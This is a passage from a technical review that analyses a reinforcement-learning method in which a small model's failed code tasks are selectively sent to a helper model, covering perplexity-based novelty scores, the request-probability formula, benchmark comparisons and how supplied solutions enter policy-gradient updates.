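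If y is the solver's own attempt, the score estimates how uncertain the solver was about what to write. Zhang and colleagues sample attempts at a temperature of 1, so each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns it. The expected sum of the negative log-probabilities then equals the entropy of the solver's responses, which measures how widely they are spread. This uncertainty often accompanies unfamiliarity but can also arise without it. For example, a model that perfectly understood a request for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and chose evenly, would have a perplexity of 100.

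When every attempt at a task has failed, a high novelty score means the solver hesitated, and a low score means it was confidently wrong. Self-aware RL favours tasks with high scores, but there is a case for favouring those with low scores. A solver that is sure of a wrong answer will probably repeat it, so it is less likely to succeed without help than one that hesitates, whose attempts vary and might include a correct one if it made another eight. Zhang and colleagues tested novelty only in combination with difficulty, so their results don't show whether the novelty score helps at all.

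### Noise, wording and length

Some tasks have high perplexity because they contain nothing the solver can learn. Suppose the generator writes a function that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a string of 64 characters that looks random, so the solver can do little better than guess among 16 possibilities for each character. If each character is one token, the perplexity of its answer is about 16. The task would rank as highly novel, but no worked solution will teach a small model to calculate these hashes reliably in its reasoning. The helper would probably get it wrong too, so the request would be wasted. Malformed or garbled text can also raise perplexity without offering anything to learn.

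Perplexity also depends on wording. If a model is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "therefore", its perplexity at that token is 3, even if it would give the same answer after any of them.

Perplexity can hide a model's doubt about a crucial token when the response is long. If that token has a probability of 0.05 and every other token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token response has a perplexity of 2.8. A 500-token response has a perplexity of 1.06, compared with 1.05 without the doubtful token. When a solver reasons at length before answering, perplexity therefore mostly reflects how predictable its prose is.

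One way to reduce these effects is to compare two probabilities for the same text. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) describes a training bonus based on this comparison. The model writes some reasoning and an answer, and the trainer calculates the answer's log-perplexity with and without the reasoning. The bonus depends on how much the reasoning lowered the log-perplexity. The answer is identical in both calculations, so much of the effect of its wording and length cancels out. The method keeps the bonus very small, at no more than 0.002, and uses it only for mathematics.

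### Likelihood as a detector of unfamiliar input

A model can give higher probability to unfamiliar data than to the data it was trained on. In experiments, image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that likelihood alone cannot identify a model's training set or similar inputs, and that the tested models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning.

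The error is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data, according to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Correcting for complexity made likelihood an effective detector of unfamiliar data, which suggests that likelihood contains information about familiarity, but also a lot about complexity.

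*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation, which is that familiar inputs need not be the most probable ones. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads, and anyone who saw 100 in a row would suspect a different coin. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.67, compared with about 1.96 for a typical sequence, so unusually low perplexity can also be a sign of unfamiliar input. Nalisnick and colleagues built a test that checks whether likelihoods are typical rather than high, and it detected unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases.

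By analogy, a repetitive function could have low perplexity even if its purpose were new to the solver. However, these experiments used image models and scored the input itself, whereas the novelty score applies to a response.

Yang and colleagues provide closer evidence by comparing their trained self-assessment with signals that need no training. For each signal, they chose a cut-off on 500 calibration questions and used it to predict which test questions the model could solve. One signal was the perplexity of the question. Another was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's answer, which is one divided by the answer's perplexity. A third was internal confidence, a method from Chen and colleagues. The model is asked whether it can answer the question, but it doesn't have to write anything. The method calculates the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the model's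 layers at the last six prompt tokens, giving most weight to the final token and layer.

The table gives each signal's macro-F1 for choosing between solving and delegating.

| Signal | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, mathematics | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice at a matched rate | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Perplexity of the question | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
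| Internal confidence | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Token probability of the model's answer | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The perplexity of the question did worse than chance in three of the four cases. On mathematics, this may be because school word problems contain arbitrary names, objects and numbers, which are hard to predict, while competition problems use more standard phrases. The easier questions would then have higher perplexity. If Zhang and colleagues had measured confusion about the task description this way, they might have got a worse signal than the one they used.

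The perplexity of the model's own answer predicted failure better than chance every time, but self-aware RL already includes a forecast of failure. The better the novelty score predicts difficulty, the less likely it is to add separate information about unfamiliarity. The comparison also covers all questions, not just those the model has repeatedly failed.

Agreement among answers did best in all four cases. Unlike perplexity, it compares only the final answers, so differences in wording don't affect it. Among failed tasks, it could distinguish a solver that gave the same wrong answer eight times from one that gave eight different answers.

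### Perplexity as an exploration bonus

Other researchers use perplexity to encourage a model to try unusual answers during RLVR, without outside help. Their experiments show how the relationship between perplexity and correctness changes as a model trains.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a bonus to each attempt's reward, using the same formula as the novelty score. If r is the ordinary reward and B is the average negative log-probability of the attempt, the new reward is

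r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B),

where α scales the surprise, κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward, and ω sets its weight at each stage of training. Without the limit, a model could raise its reward by writing strange, low-quality text. Among right answers, the bonus favours surprising ones. If wrong answers have a negative reward, it also makes confident mistakes cost more than hesitant ones. This can create differences between attempts even when all of them fail, so GRPO would have something to learn from. If wrong answers simply earn 0, the limit is 0 as well and a failed group still provides no signal.

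Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. The bonus raised its average on four benchmarks from 48.2 with ordinary GRPO to 50.6, but this gain depended on reducing ω over time. With a constant ω, the average was 48.2, the same as without a bonus. Reducing ω linearly gave 48.7, and the best result came from keeping it high early on and then cutting it sharply.

They also found a problem they call "calibration collapse". Early in ordinary GRPO training, right answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones. The gap narrowed and eventually disappeared as training continued, so perplexity no longer indicated which answers were right. The gap remained when training included the bonus.

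*DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on groups of attempts that are all wrong or all right. The method records the perplexity and correctness of attempts from the two most recent batches, then finds the perplexity threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. If all attempts at a task fail and their average perplexity is below the threshold, the method treats the attempt with the highest perplexity as correct. This pushes the model away from its confident mistake and towards more varied answers. The method leaves high-perplexity failed groups alone, because the model is already exploring. If all attempts are right but their perplexity is above the threshold, it penalises the attempt with the highest perplexity.

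So DiPO intervenes when the model fails confidently, while self-aware RL tends to ask for help when the model fails hesitantly. The two methods rest on different assumptions about which failed tasks need attention, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since encouraging varied answers is a different intervention from supplying a solution.

Li and colleagues compared their method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with both right and wrong answers. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

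| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 49.43 | 53.23 |
| Perplexity used directly as a reward in uniform groups | 47.55 | 50.86 |
| Most surprising attempt relabelled in every uniform group | 47.23 | 51.37 |
| DiPO, with the perplexity threshold | 50.55 | 54.79 |

Li and colleagues tried two forms of reward, and with both, encouraging surprise in every failed group lowered the scores. Scores rose only when they limited this encouragement to confident failures and, in groups where every answer was right, discouraged surprise only where perplexity was high. Even then, the gains were between one and two points.

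Li and colleagues also tested the bonus from *CDE*. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the six-benchmark average by 0.16 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.13 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but lowered it by 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B. Dai and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. On roughly the same four benchmarks, Li and colleagues found a gain of 0.8 for that model. The original result may depend on the details of the training run.

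Perplexity may also be unreliable early in training. Li and colleagues report that low perplexity may not go with correct answers at first, so their method does nothing until recent data show a clear relationship between the two. Self-aware RL has no such check on its novelty score. It compares each task with recent ones, which corrects for a general rise or fall in perplexity, but this would not help if high perplexity stopped being informative. Self-aware RL waits 50 steps before using its helper, which may have happened to avoid the worst of the early period.

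### Separating inexperience from ambiguity

A model can be uncertain because it has too little experience (epistemic uncertainty) or because several answers are reasonable (aleatoric uncertainty). Training can correct only epistemic uncertainty, so that kind is more relevant to deciding when help is worth learning from. The perplexity of a single attempt doesn't separate the two.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) estimate both kinds with dropout, which switches off a random part of a neural network. They run a small game-playing network 100 times on the same situation, with a different random 20% switched off each time, and compare the probabilities it gives each move.

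Suppose every run gives left and right a 50% chance each. The predictions all indicate that the situation is ambiguous, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Now suppose half the runs give left a 100% chance and the other half give right a 100% chance. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because the conflicting predictions suggest that the network hasn't learned what to do. Both cases average to 50% left and 50% right, so a measure based only on the average could not distinguish them.

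Their system, ASK, adds the two kinds together and consults a language model when the total passes a threshold. The total equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. It would be the same in both examples.

Monteiro and colleagues tested ASK on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. On new maps of the same size as the training maps, help from the language model made almost no difference. They then tested networks trained on 8-by-8 maps on smaller ones. On 4-by-4 maps, the network alone never reached the goal, but with help from a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, it succeeded 95% of the time. On 7-by-7 maps, it succeeded 58% of the time with the 32-billion-parameter model and 68% with the 72-billion-parameter model. Language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters barely helped on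 any of the smaller maps.

Because ASK consulted the language model at every step on these unfamiliar maps, its results show that a capable enough helper can keep the network from failing, but not whether uncertainty can identify the steps that need help. The helper only chose moves during play, and the network didn't learn from its help. Running a language model 100 times over a long solution would also take much more compute than running a small game-playing network 100 times.

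Dai and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive way to measure disagreement within a language model. Some RL algorithms train a critic, a component that predicts the reward of an unfinished answer. The researchers gave the critic up to sixteen output heads, trained each on a different random subset of the model's attempts, and measured how much the heads' predictions varied. Disagreement fell as training progressed. It was also lower on training problems than on two sets the model had not trained on, one of mathematics problems and one of science questions.

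This is how a measure of unfamiliarity should behave, and it is more direct evidence than Zhang and colleagues offer for their novelty score. But Dai and colleagues used the disagreement as an exploration bonus, not to select tasks for outside help. Self-aware RL would also need a critic to use it, because REINFORCE++ does not train one.

### Choosing medical questions to learn from

Yang and colleagues tested whether likelihood or a model's self-assessment better predicts which training examples are useful. They took 50,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection and selected 5%, 10% or 20% of them by various rules. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the selected questions and their correct answers, and measured accuracy on 500 other questions.

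Two of the rules used the model's loss on the correct answer. This loss has the same formula as the novelty score, except that y is the correct answer instead of the model's own attempt. A high loss means that the correct answer surprised the model. This alone is not a good reason to train on a question, because the answer given as correct may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous or the material may be far too advanced.

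A third rule used the self-assessment model, which Yang and colleagues had trained on other science questions to choose between solving and delegating. The rule first removed the 20% of questions with the lowest loss and the 20% with the highest. It then selected the remaining questions that the model was most likely to delegate.

| Selected questions | 1.7B model: 5% | 1.7B: 10% | 1.7B: 20% | 4B model: 5% | 4B: 10% | 4B: 20% |
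|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Middle losses, most likely to delegate | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without fine-tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 and the 4-billion-parameter model 0.42. Training on all 50,000 questions raised these scores to 0.44 and 0.48. Selecting the questions with the highest loss did badly in every setting. With the 5% budget, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 0.27, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

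The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher with 2,500 questions chosen by self-assessment than with the whole pool. The smaller model gained much less. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so self-assessment's lead over the lowest-loss rule could be due to chance at any one budget. At 10%, random selection did just as well for the smaller model, scoring 0.45.

The larger model's gain doesn't seem to come from removing the extreme losses. Yang and colleagues include a "random-band" control, presumably a random choice from the same middle range. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 at both 5% and 10%, against 0.43 with random selection from the whole pool. Ranking by the probability of delegation added another 12 or 13 points. They expected this ranking to pick too many hopeless or faulty questions unless they removed the extremes first, but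 they report no run without that step.

The failure of high-loss selection suggests that self-aware RL may have a similar problem, because its novelty score ranks tasks higher the more surprising the attempt is, with no upper limit. The evidence is indirect, since high loss measures how surprising the correct answer is, not the attempt, and wrong labels are less of a danger when a Python interpreter calculates the answers. An upper cut-off would still be easy to add, and it would remove tasks like the SHA-256 puzzle before they reached the helper.

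## Choosing which failed tasks deserve a request

Self-aware RL combines the difficulty forecast and the novelty score into a single utility score, which influences whether a failed task goes to the helper. When a Python interpreter finds that all the attempts are wrong, a formula gives the task a probability, and a random draw determines whether the helper sees it. The model's assessment of itself affects only that probability. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "proactively requests external data" when it recognises a task as too hard, but the model never writes a request or chooses to make one.

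### All attempts must fail

If the solver gets a task right even once, the task isn't sent to the helper, even if the generator forecast that every attempt would fail. So the forecast can prevent a request but can't trigger one. Suppose the generator forecasts six correct attempts out of eight and the solver gets none. If the true success rate were 75%, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 65,000 tasks, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong. A solution might be especially useful here because the model misjudged the task so badly, but the task's difficulty score is low, so it will probably go without help.

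Eight failures are also a noisy trigger, since they are compatible with true success rates of up to about 31%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows how unstable such labels can be. Each of five runs picked out between 145 and 150 hard prompts from the same candidates, but evidently these were partly different sets, because the published rule for combining the runs returned 74 prompts and an alternative rule returned 228. How well such labels reproduce depends on the number of attempts and on how many prompts lie near the threshold.

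*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) used a much stricter trigger. Qwen3-1.7B made 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems and never solved 147 of them. At 95% confidence, 64 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 4.6%. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, the model still failed eight attempts out of eight on more than three quarters of the 147, so most of them were out of reach. This check takes eight times as many attempts per problem as the one in self-aware RL, which is practical for a fixed set of problems checked once, but less so when a generator writes new tasks at every step.

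### Combining difficulty and novelty

The difficulty score is one minus the forecast success rate, so it lies between 0 and 1, while the novelty score has no upper limit. To put them on the same scale, Zhang and colleagues convert each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a task's score is above or below the average for recent tasks. They keep the recent tasks in a fixed-length buffer, where each new task replaces the oldest, but they don't report the buffer's length. The utility score is the average of the two z-scores.

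For example, suppose the tasks in the buffer have an average difficulty of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an average novelty of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. (These figures are invented.) The solver fails a task for which the generator had forecast two correct attempts out of eight, and the novelty score is 0.35. The z-scores are

difficulty: (0.75 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 1.75

novelty: (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.10 = 0.50

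and the utility score is 1.125.

The score is relative to recent tasks, so some tasks will always be above average. It therefore can't show when all recent tasks are worth help, or when none are.

The comparison also depends on how much the forecasts vary. If they vary little, a rating slightly above the usual ones would count as extreme difficulty. For example, if the generator kept to its target of medium difficulty and rated half its tasks 4/8 and half 5/8, the standard deviation would be only 0.0625, and a task rated 6/8 would be three standard deviations above the average.

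Novelty can outweigh difficulty more easily than the reverse. In the invented buffer, the highest possible difficulty z-score is 3, for a task that the generator predicts the solver will fail every time. A garbled task could easily have a novelty z-score of 6. Even with a difficulty z-score of −1, its utility score would be 2.5, which makes a request almost certain if all the attempts fail.

### From a score to a probability

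The probability of a request for a failed task x with utility score z(x) is

p(x) = Φ( γ · [ z(x) + Φ⁻¹(τ) · √(1 + 1/γ²) ] ).

Φ(a) is the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The setting τ is meant to fix the average probability of a request. The setting γ controls how sharply the probability rises with the score.

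Zhang and colleagues use τ = 0.1 and γ = 5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.282 and √(1 + 1/25) ≈ 1.020, the formula becomes

p(x) ≈ Φ( 5 · [ z(x) − 1.307 ] ).

| Utility score | Probability of a request |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.0001 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 1.31 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | above 0.999 |

The formula is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/γ, here 0.2, to the utility score and requesting a solution if the result exceeds 1.307. With a very large γ, there would be almost no noise and the cut-off would be fixed at 1.282, the value exceeded by a tenth of a standard normal distribution. The square root raises the cut-off slightly to allow for the extra spread from the noise. With γ close to zero, the noise would far outweigh the score, and the probability of a request would be close to τ for every failed task.

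At γ = 5, a small difference in the forecast can greatly change the chance of a request. The task in the example has a utility score of 1.125 and an 18% chance of a request. If the generator had forecast one correct attempt in eight instead of two, the utility score would be 1.44 and the chance 74%. A difference of one attempt deserves that much weight only if the generator's forecasts are very precise.

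### Why τ is not the request rate

Zhang and colleagues state that the average of p(x) equals τ. This is true if the utility scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each z-score has a variance of 1 across the buffer, but the average of the two usually has less, because a task that is extreme in one respect is often ordinary in the other. If the correlation between difficulty and novelty is ρ, the variance of the utility score is

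v = (1 + ρ) / 2,

which equals 1 only if the two signals are perfectly correlated. For normally distributed scores with variance v, the average probability is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) · √( (1 + γ²) / (1 + γ²v) ) ).

If the signals are uncorrelated, v is 0.5 and the average probability is 3.8%, not 10%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 7.1%, and a correlation of −0.5 gives 0.8%. Standardising the utility score again after averaging would restore its variance to 1.

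This calculation covers all the tasks in the buffer, but the rule applies only to those the solver failed. If the forecasts have any predictive value, failed tasks have higher difficulty scores than the rest, and therefore a higher average probability. The scores also may not be normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues plot them on an axis that runs up to 8, while a standard normal variable exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000.

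In the actual run, the 157 requests covered 1.2% of all tasks, or 1.6% of the 9,600 tasks after the 50-step delay. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed completely, but the solver's average success rate was around 0.6, so at most about 40% could have. The average probability that a completely failed task led to a request was therefore at least about 4%. It would have been 10% if 1,570 of those 9,600 tasks (16%) had failed completely.

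Raising τ produces more requests, but a trainer can't predict the request rate from τ alone. The rate also depends on how often the solver fails, how the two signals correlate and how much the failed tasks differ from the rest.

### The results

Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with three other trained versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model: their own run of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, self-aware RL without the helper, and self-aware RL with the helper but with the ranking of tasks by utility randomly shuffled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each mathematics benchmark and the average over three coding benchmarks. AIME combines the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, and AMC'23 comes from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

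| Version | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME | OlympiadBench | AMC'23 | Mathematics average | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.0 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 51.2 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 43.6 | 21.0 | 1.7 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 53.0 |
| Self-aware RL, no helper | 59.6 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 53.3 |
| Self-aware RL, shuffled ranking | 59.2 | 23.9 | 1.7 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 53.6 |
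| Self-aware RL, full method | 63.6 | 25.4 | 3.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 53.9 |

The "53.8% relative improvement" in the paper's abstract is the rise in the mathematics average from 21.0 to 32.3. Of those 11.3 points, 7.0 came without outside solutions and 4.3 came with the helper.

The code scores barely moved, although all the training tasks were about code. The four trained versions scored within 0.9 points of one another, and the version with the shuffled ranking did best on two of the three coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the base model was already strong at code and had little room to improve, and that long reasoning about programs improved its general reasoning. The second suggestion would explain why the gain is in mathematics, but they don't test it.

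The advantage of self-aware RL looks much smaller against the Absolute Zero Reasoner's published results, which are better than those Zhang and colleagues obtained for it. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the Absolute Zero Reasoner, trained the same base model and report a rise in mathematics from 18.8 to 26.5. They average six scores, because they count the two AIME papers separately. Averaged that way, Zhang and colleagues' results are 17.5 for the base model, 18.9 for their run of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, 23.9 for self-aware RL without the helper and 27.4 with it. The full method therefore leads their own run of the Absolute Zero Reasoner by 8.5 points, but Zhao and colleagues' result by only 0.9. In code, Zhao and colleagues' 54.9 is higher than the full method's 53.9. The two teams' evaluations differ somewhat, though, as their scores for the base model show, and Zhao and colleagues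 trained on three kinds of task at each step, which may have given their model more practice.

That problem doesn't affect the comparisons between versions of self-aware RL, which are the ones that bear on the request rule.

### Five problems on AMC'23

The helper raised the AMC'23 score from 27.5 to 40.0. The average covers five benchmarks, so this 12.5-point rise accounts for 2.5 points of the 4.3-point average gain. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is 2.2 points.

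*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of AMC'23 with only 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 points. All the AMC'23 scores that Zhang and colleagues report are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that they used the same 40 problems and scored one answer to each. If so, the rise from 27.5 to 40.0 would mean 16 correct answers instead of 11.

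Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which affects the answers a model produces. Scores on AMC'23 varied by up to 13 points. In a larger comparison with ten seeds per model, the standard deviation on AMC'23 was mostly between 3 and 6 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. They also retested a method whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, and found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model.

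The larger benchmarks offer better evidence. MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench have 500, 272 and 675 problems, according to *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025). With the 60 AIME problems and the 40 from AMC'23, the total is 1,547. The percentages correspond to about 550 correct answers without the helper, 557 with the shuffled ranking and 601 with the full method.

So the gain remains when every problem has equal weight. The full method solved about 51 more problems than the version without the helper, and AMC'23 accounts for only five of them. With a separate test of this size for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 27 problems. Both versions were tested on the same problems, which usually makes a comparison more precise, so luck in the choice of problems probably does not explain the whole gain.

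Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Two runs with identical settings generate different tasks and attempts, so their scores can differ. Zhang and colleagues give one score per setting and no measure of spread between runs, so we can't tell whether a difference of 4.3 points is unusual. They tested only one small model. Doubling τ to 0.2 also eliminated the gain, which could mean that too much help does harm, or that scores vary by several points from run to run.

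### What the shuffled ranking tests

The shuffled ranking is the most informative comparison in the paper because it separates the effect of receiving solutions from that of choosing which tasks to request them for. It raised the mathematics average by only 0.4 points over no help. Taken at face value, this result means that nearly all the benefit of the helper depends on sending it the right tasks.

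This would be a large effect from a small intervention. If the solver made eight attempts per task, it made about 76,800 from step 51 on, or about 490 for each of the 157 requests. Some of the helper's answers were presumably wrong and therefore unused, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many.

Training on a small number of hard problems can still improve a model substantially, though. From the 147 problems, Zhu and Han removed the 11 that their helper, DeepSeek-V3.2, could not solve, then kept the 128 with the shortest combined text. They trained Qwen3-1.7B only on these, with hints from the helper's solutions that they gradually withdrew. Its average on nine benchmarks rose from 36.8 to 47.3, compared with 44.3 for GRPO on all 2,000 problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 22.9 to 34.0, compared with 31.3 for GRPO. These scores average eight answers per problem, so they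 are less noisy than scores based on one answer. But Zhu and Han used the same 128 problems for all 1,200 training steps, whereas self-aware RL keeps generating new tasks and gets help with each chosen one as it comes up.

Zhu and Han used no difficulty forecast or novelty score, and kept nearly every failed problem that the helper could solve. This suggests that elaborate ranking may be unnecessary when the failed problems are few and come from a curated collection. Ranking could matter more in self-aware RL, because a generator that writes its own puzzles will produce more worthless ones. Zhu and Han did not compare ways of choosing among the failures, so their results don't settle whether ranking helps.

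Some details of the shuffled run are unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe shuffling "the sorted problems", but their formula gives each task its own probability and doesn't require sorting. They also don't say whether the shuffled run made as many requests or received as many correct solutions as the unshuffled one. A helper is more likely to fail on harder tasks, so two runs with equal numbers of requests could provide different numbers of solutions to learn from.

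Zhang and colleagues also show that the tasks sent to the helper had much higher utility scores than those the filter rejected. They take this as evidence that the filter works, but the formula favours high scores by design, so the difference doesn't show that high-scoring tasks are better to learn from.

### Neither signal on its own

Zhang and colleagues tested the difficulty and novelty signals only together, so even if the ranking works, one might produce all the benefit while the other adds only noise.

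*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests perplexity by itself, but for choosing tokens instead of tasks. In its method, MENTOR, a stronger model takes over at selected points while the learner, Qwen2.5-7B, writes its solutions. The table compares several ways of choosing those points.

| Tokens left to the stronger model | MATH | AIME 2024 |
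|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 76.8 | 14.2 |
| A random 20% | 77.6 | 14.8 |
| The 20% with the highest perplexity | 77.0 | 13.3 |
| Roughly the 20% with the highest entropy | 80.8 | 17.0 |
| Roughly the 5% with the highest entropy | 81.4 | 18.3 |

Choosing by perplexity was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by entropy was clearly better on MATH, and the gain was nearly as large at 20%, so it didn't come from using the stronger model less. The entropy of a token measures how evenly the learner's probability is spread over all the possible next tokens, while its perplexity depends only on the probability of the token the learner picked. A learner that is 99% sure of the next token will occasionally pick another by chance, and that token will have very high perplexity but low entropy.

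The novelty score averages over a whole response, so most of these chance effects cancel out and the result is closer to an average entropy. Perplexity's failure in MENTOR is therefore not strong evidence against using it to rank tasks. But it shows that a plausible measure of confusion can be useless for directing help, so the novelty score is worth testing separately.

### An experiment that would separate the signals

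A trainer could take the model at step 50, when the helper first becomes available, and have it generate puzzles until the solver has failed several thousand. The trainer would sort the failed puzzles into four groups, according to whether their difficulty is high or low and whether their novelty is high or low. Separate training runs would then start from the same model and differ only in which group the supplied solutions came from. Each run should use the same number of correct solutions, so that the helper's failures don't distort the comparison.

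If only difficulty matters, the two high-difficulty groups should produce equal gains. If novelty also matters, the high-novelty group should do better at the same difficulty. The low-novelty groups would also test the opposite idea, that help is most useful when the solver is confidently wrong. Two more sets of runs, one with no solutions and one with solutions to randomly chosen failures, would show whether any selection rule is worth having.

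Each version would need several runs. If the mathematics average had a standard deviation of 2 points across identical runs, which is only a guess, five runs of each version would have about an 85% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.3 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with similar reliability would take about 17 to 20 runs of each.

As a preliminary test that requires no further training, the trainer could give the solver another 64 attempts at each failed puzzle and check whether the forecast or the novelty score predicts which ones it solves. If neither does, the rule can't be saving requests by leaving out puzzles that the solver could have solved with more attempts.

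## How a supplied solution is turned into learning

The most direct way to train a model on a helper's correct solution is to treat the solution as one of the model's own attempts. The trainer can instead fine-tune the model on solutions in separate supervised rounds, have it continue from the first part of a solution, or show it a solution as a hint and train it on what it then writes.

### The advantage of a supplied solution

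The value that an RL algorithm calculates from each attempt's reward, to make the attempt more or less probable, is called its advantage.

Suppose the solver fails a task eight times and the trainer adds the helper's correct solution to the group as a ninth attempt. The rewards are eight zeros and a one, with a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.314. Under GRPO's group normalisation, the advantages are

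each failed attempt: (0 − 0.111) / 0.314 ≈ −0.35

the supplied solution: (1 − 0.111) / 0.314 ≈ +2.83.

(These figures use the population standard deviation. The earlier example, with three correct answers in eight, used the sample standard deviation, which would give −0.33 and +2.67 here.)

Without the ninth attempt, every advantage would be zero. With n failures and one supplied success, each failure has an advantage of −1/√n and the success has an advantage of +√n. The update therefore pushes the solver hardest towards the helper's text when the solver has failed most often, which is probably also when that text is least like the solver's own.

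Self-aware RL uses REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across the whole batch. The solver gets a reward of 1 for correct formatting and another 1 for a correct answer. If every attempt in a batch has the right format and 60% have the right answer, the mean reward is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. A solution to a task the solver failed eight times therefore gets no larger an advantage than a right answer to an easy task.

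When no help arrives, each of the eight wrong answers still has an advantage of −1.22, so the update makes the solver less likely to produce them. The probability they lose goes to the solver's other likely outputs, most of which are probably wrong too.

Zhang and colleagues are less clear about what happens to the failed attempts when help does arrive. In their training objective, the response to a selected task comes from the helper instead of the solver. Taken literally, this means the solution replaces the failed attempts, so nothing pushes the solver away from its wrong answers. They don't say whether one solution replaces one attempt or all eight, which could change the solution's weight in the batch eightfold.

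### The probability ratio

A trainer often makes several updates from one batch, so the model changes while it is still learning from attempts that an earlier version wrote. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies the advantage at each token by a ratio:

ratio = (current model's probability for the token) / (probability under the model that wrote it).

For the model's own attempts, the ratio starts at 1 and stays close to it. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once its ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

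Zhang and colleagues use this ratio but don't specify the denominator for text that the helper wrote. The choice matters most for tokens with low probability under the solver, such as a token that begins a key step and has a probability of 0.9 under the helper but 0.001 under the solver.

The standard correction would divide by the helper's probability, giving a ratio of about 0.001, so the solver would learn almost nothing from the token it most needs to learn. A token with a probability of 0.01 under the helper and 0.9 under the solver has a ratio of 90, so a few such tokens can dominate an update. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with these weights is often unstable and that clipping them biases the updates. The calculation is also awkward if the two models divide text into different tokens.

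The trainer could instead divide by the solver's own earlier probability, as if the solver had written the text. The ratio then starts at 1, so the unlikely token's update isn't scaled down. This is much like supervised fine-tuning weighted by the advantage. But if the trainer makes several updates per batch, clipping removes the token's contribution once its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012.

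Loosening the clipping also carries a risk. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) raised the upper clipping limit while training a model on hard problems, so that it could learn more from its rare successes. The model's choice of tokens became more random, and it solved no more problems than before. They explain that one update towards unlikely tokens takes probability from the tokens the model favoured, but is too small to make the new text likely. The model had written those successes itself, and a helper's text could well contain more tokens that the model finds unlikely.

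Self-aware RL may be less exposed to this problem than most methods. Its helper is a larger model from the same family as the solver, so their solutions are probably similar in style.

### How LUFFY weights unlikely tokens

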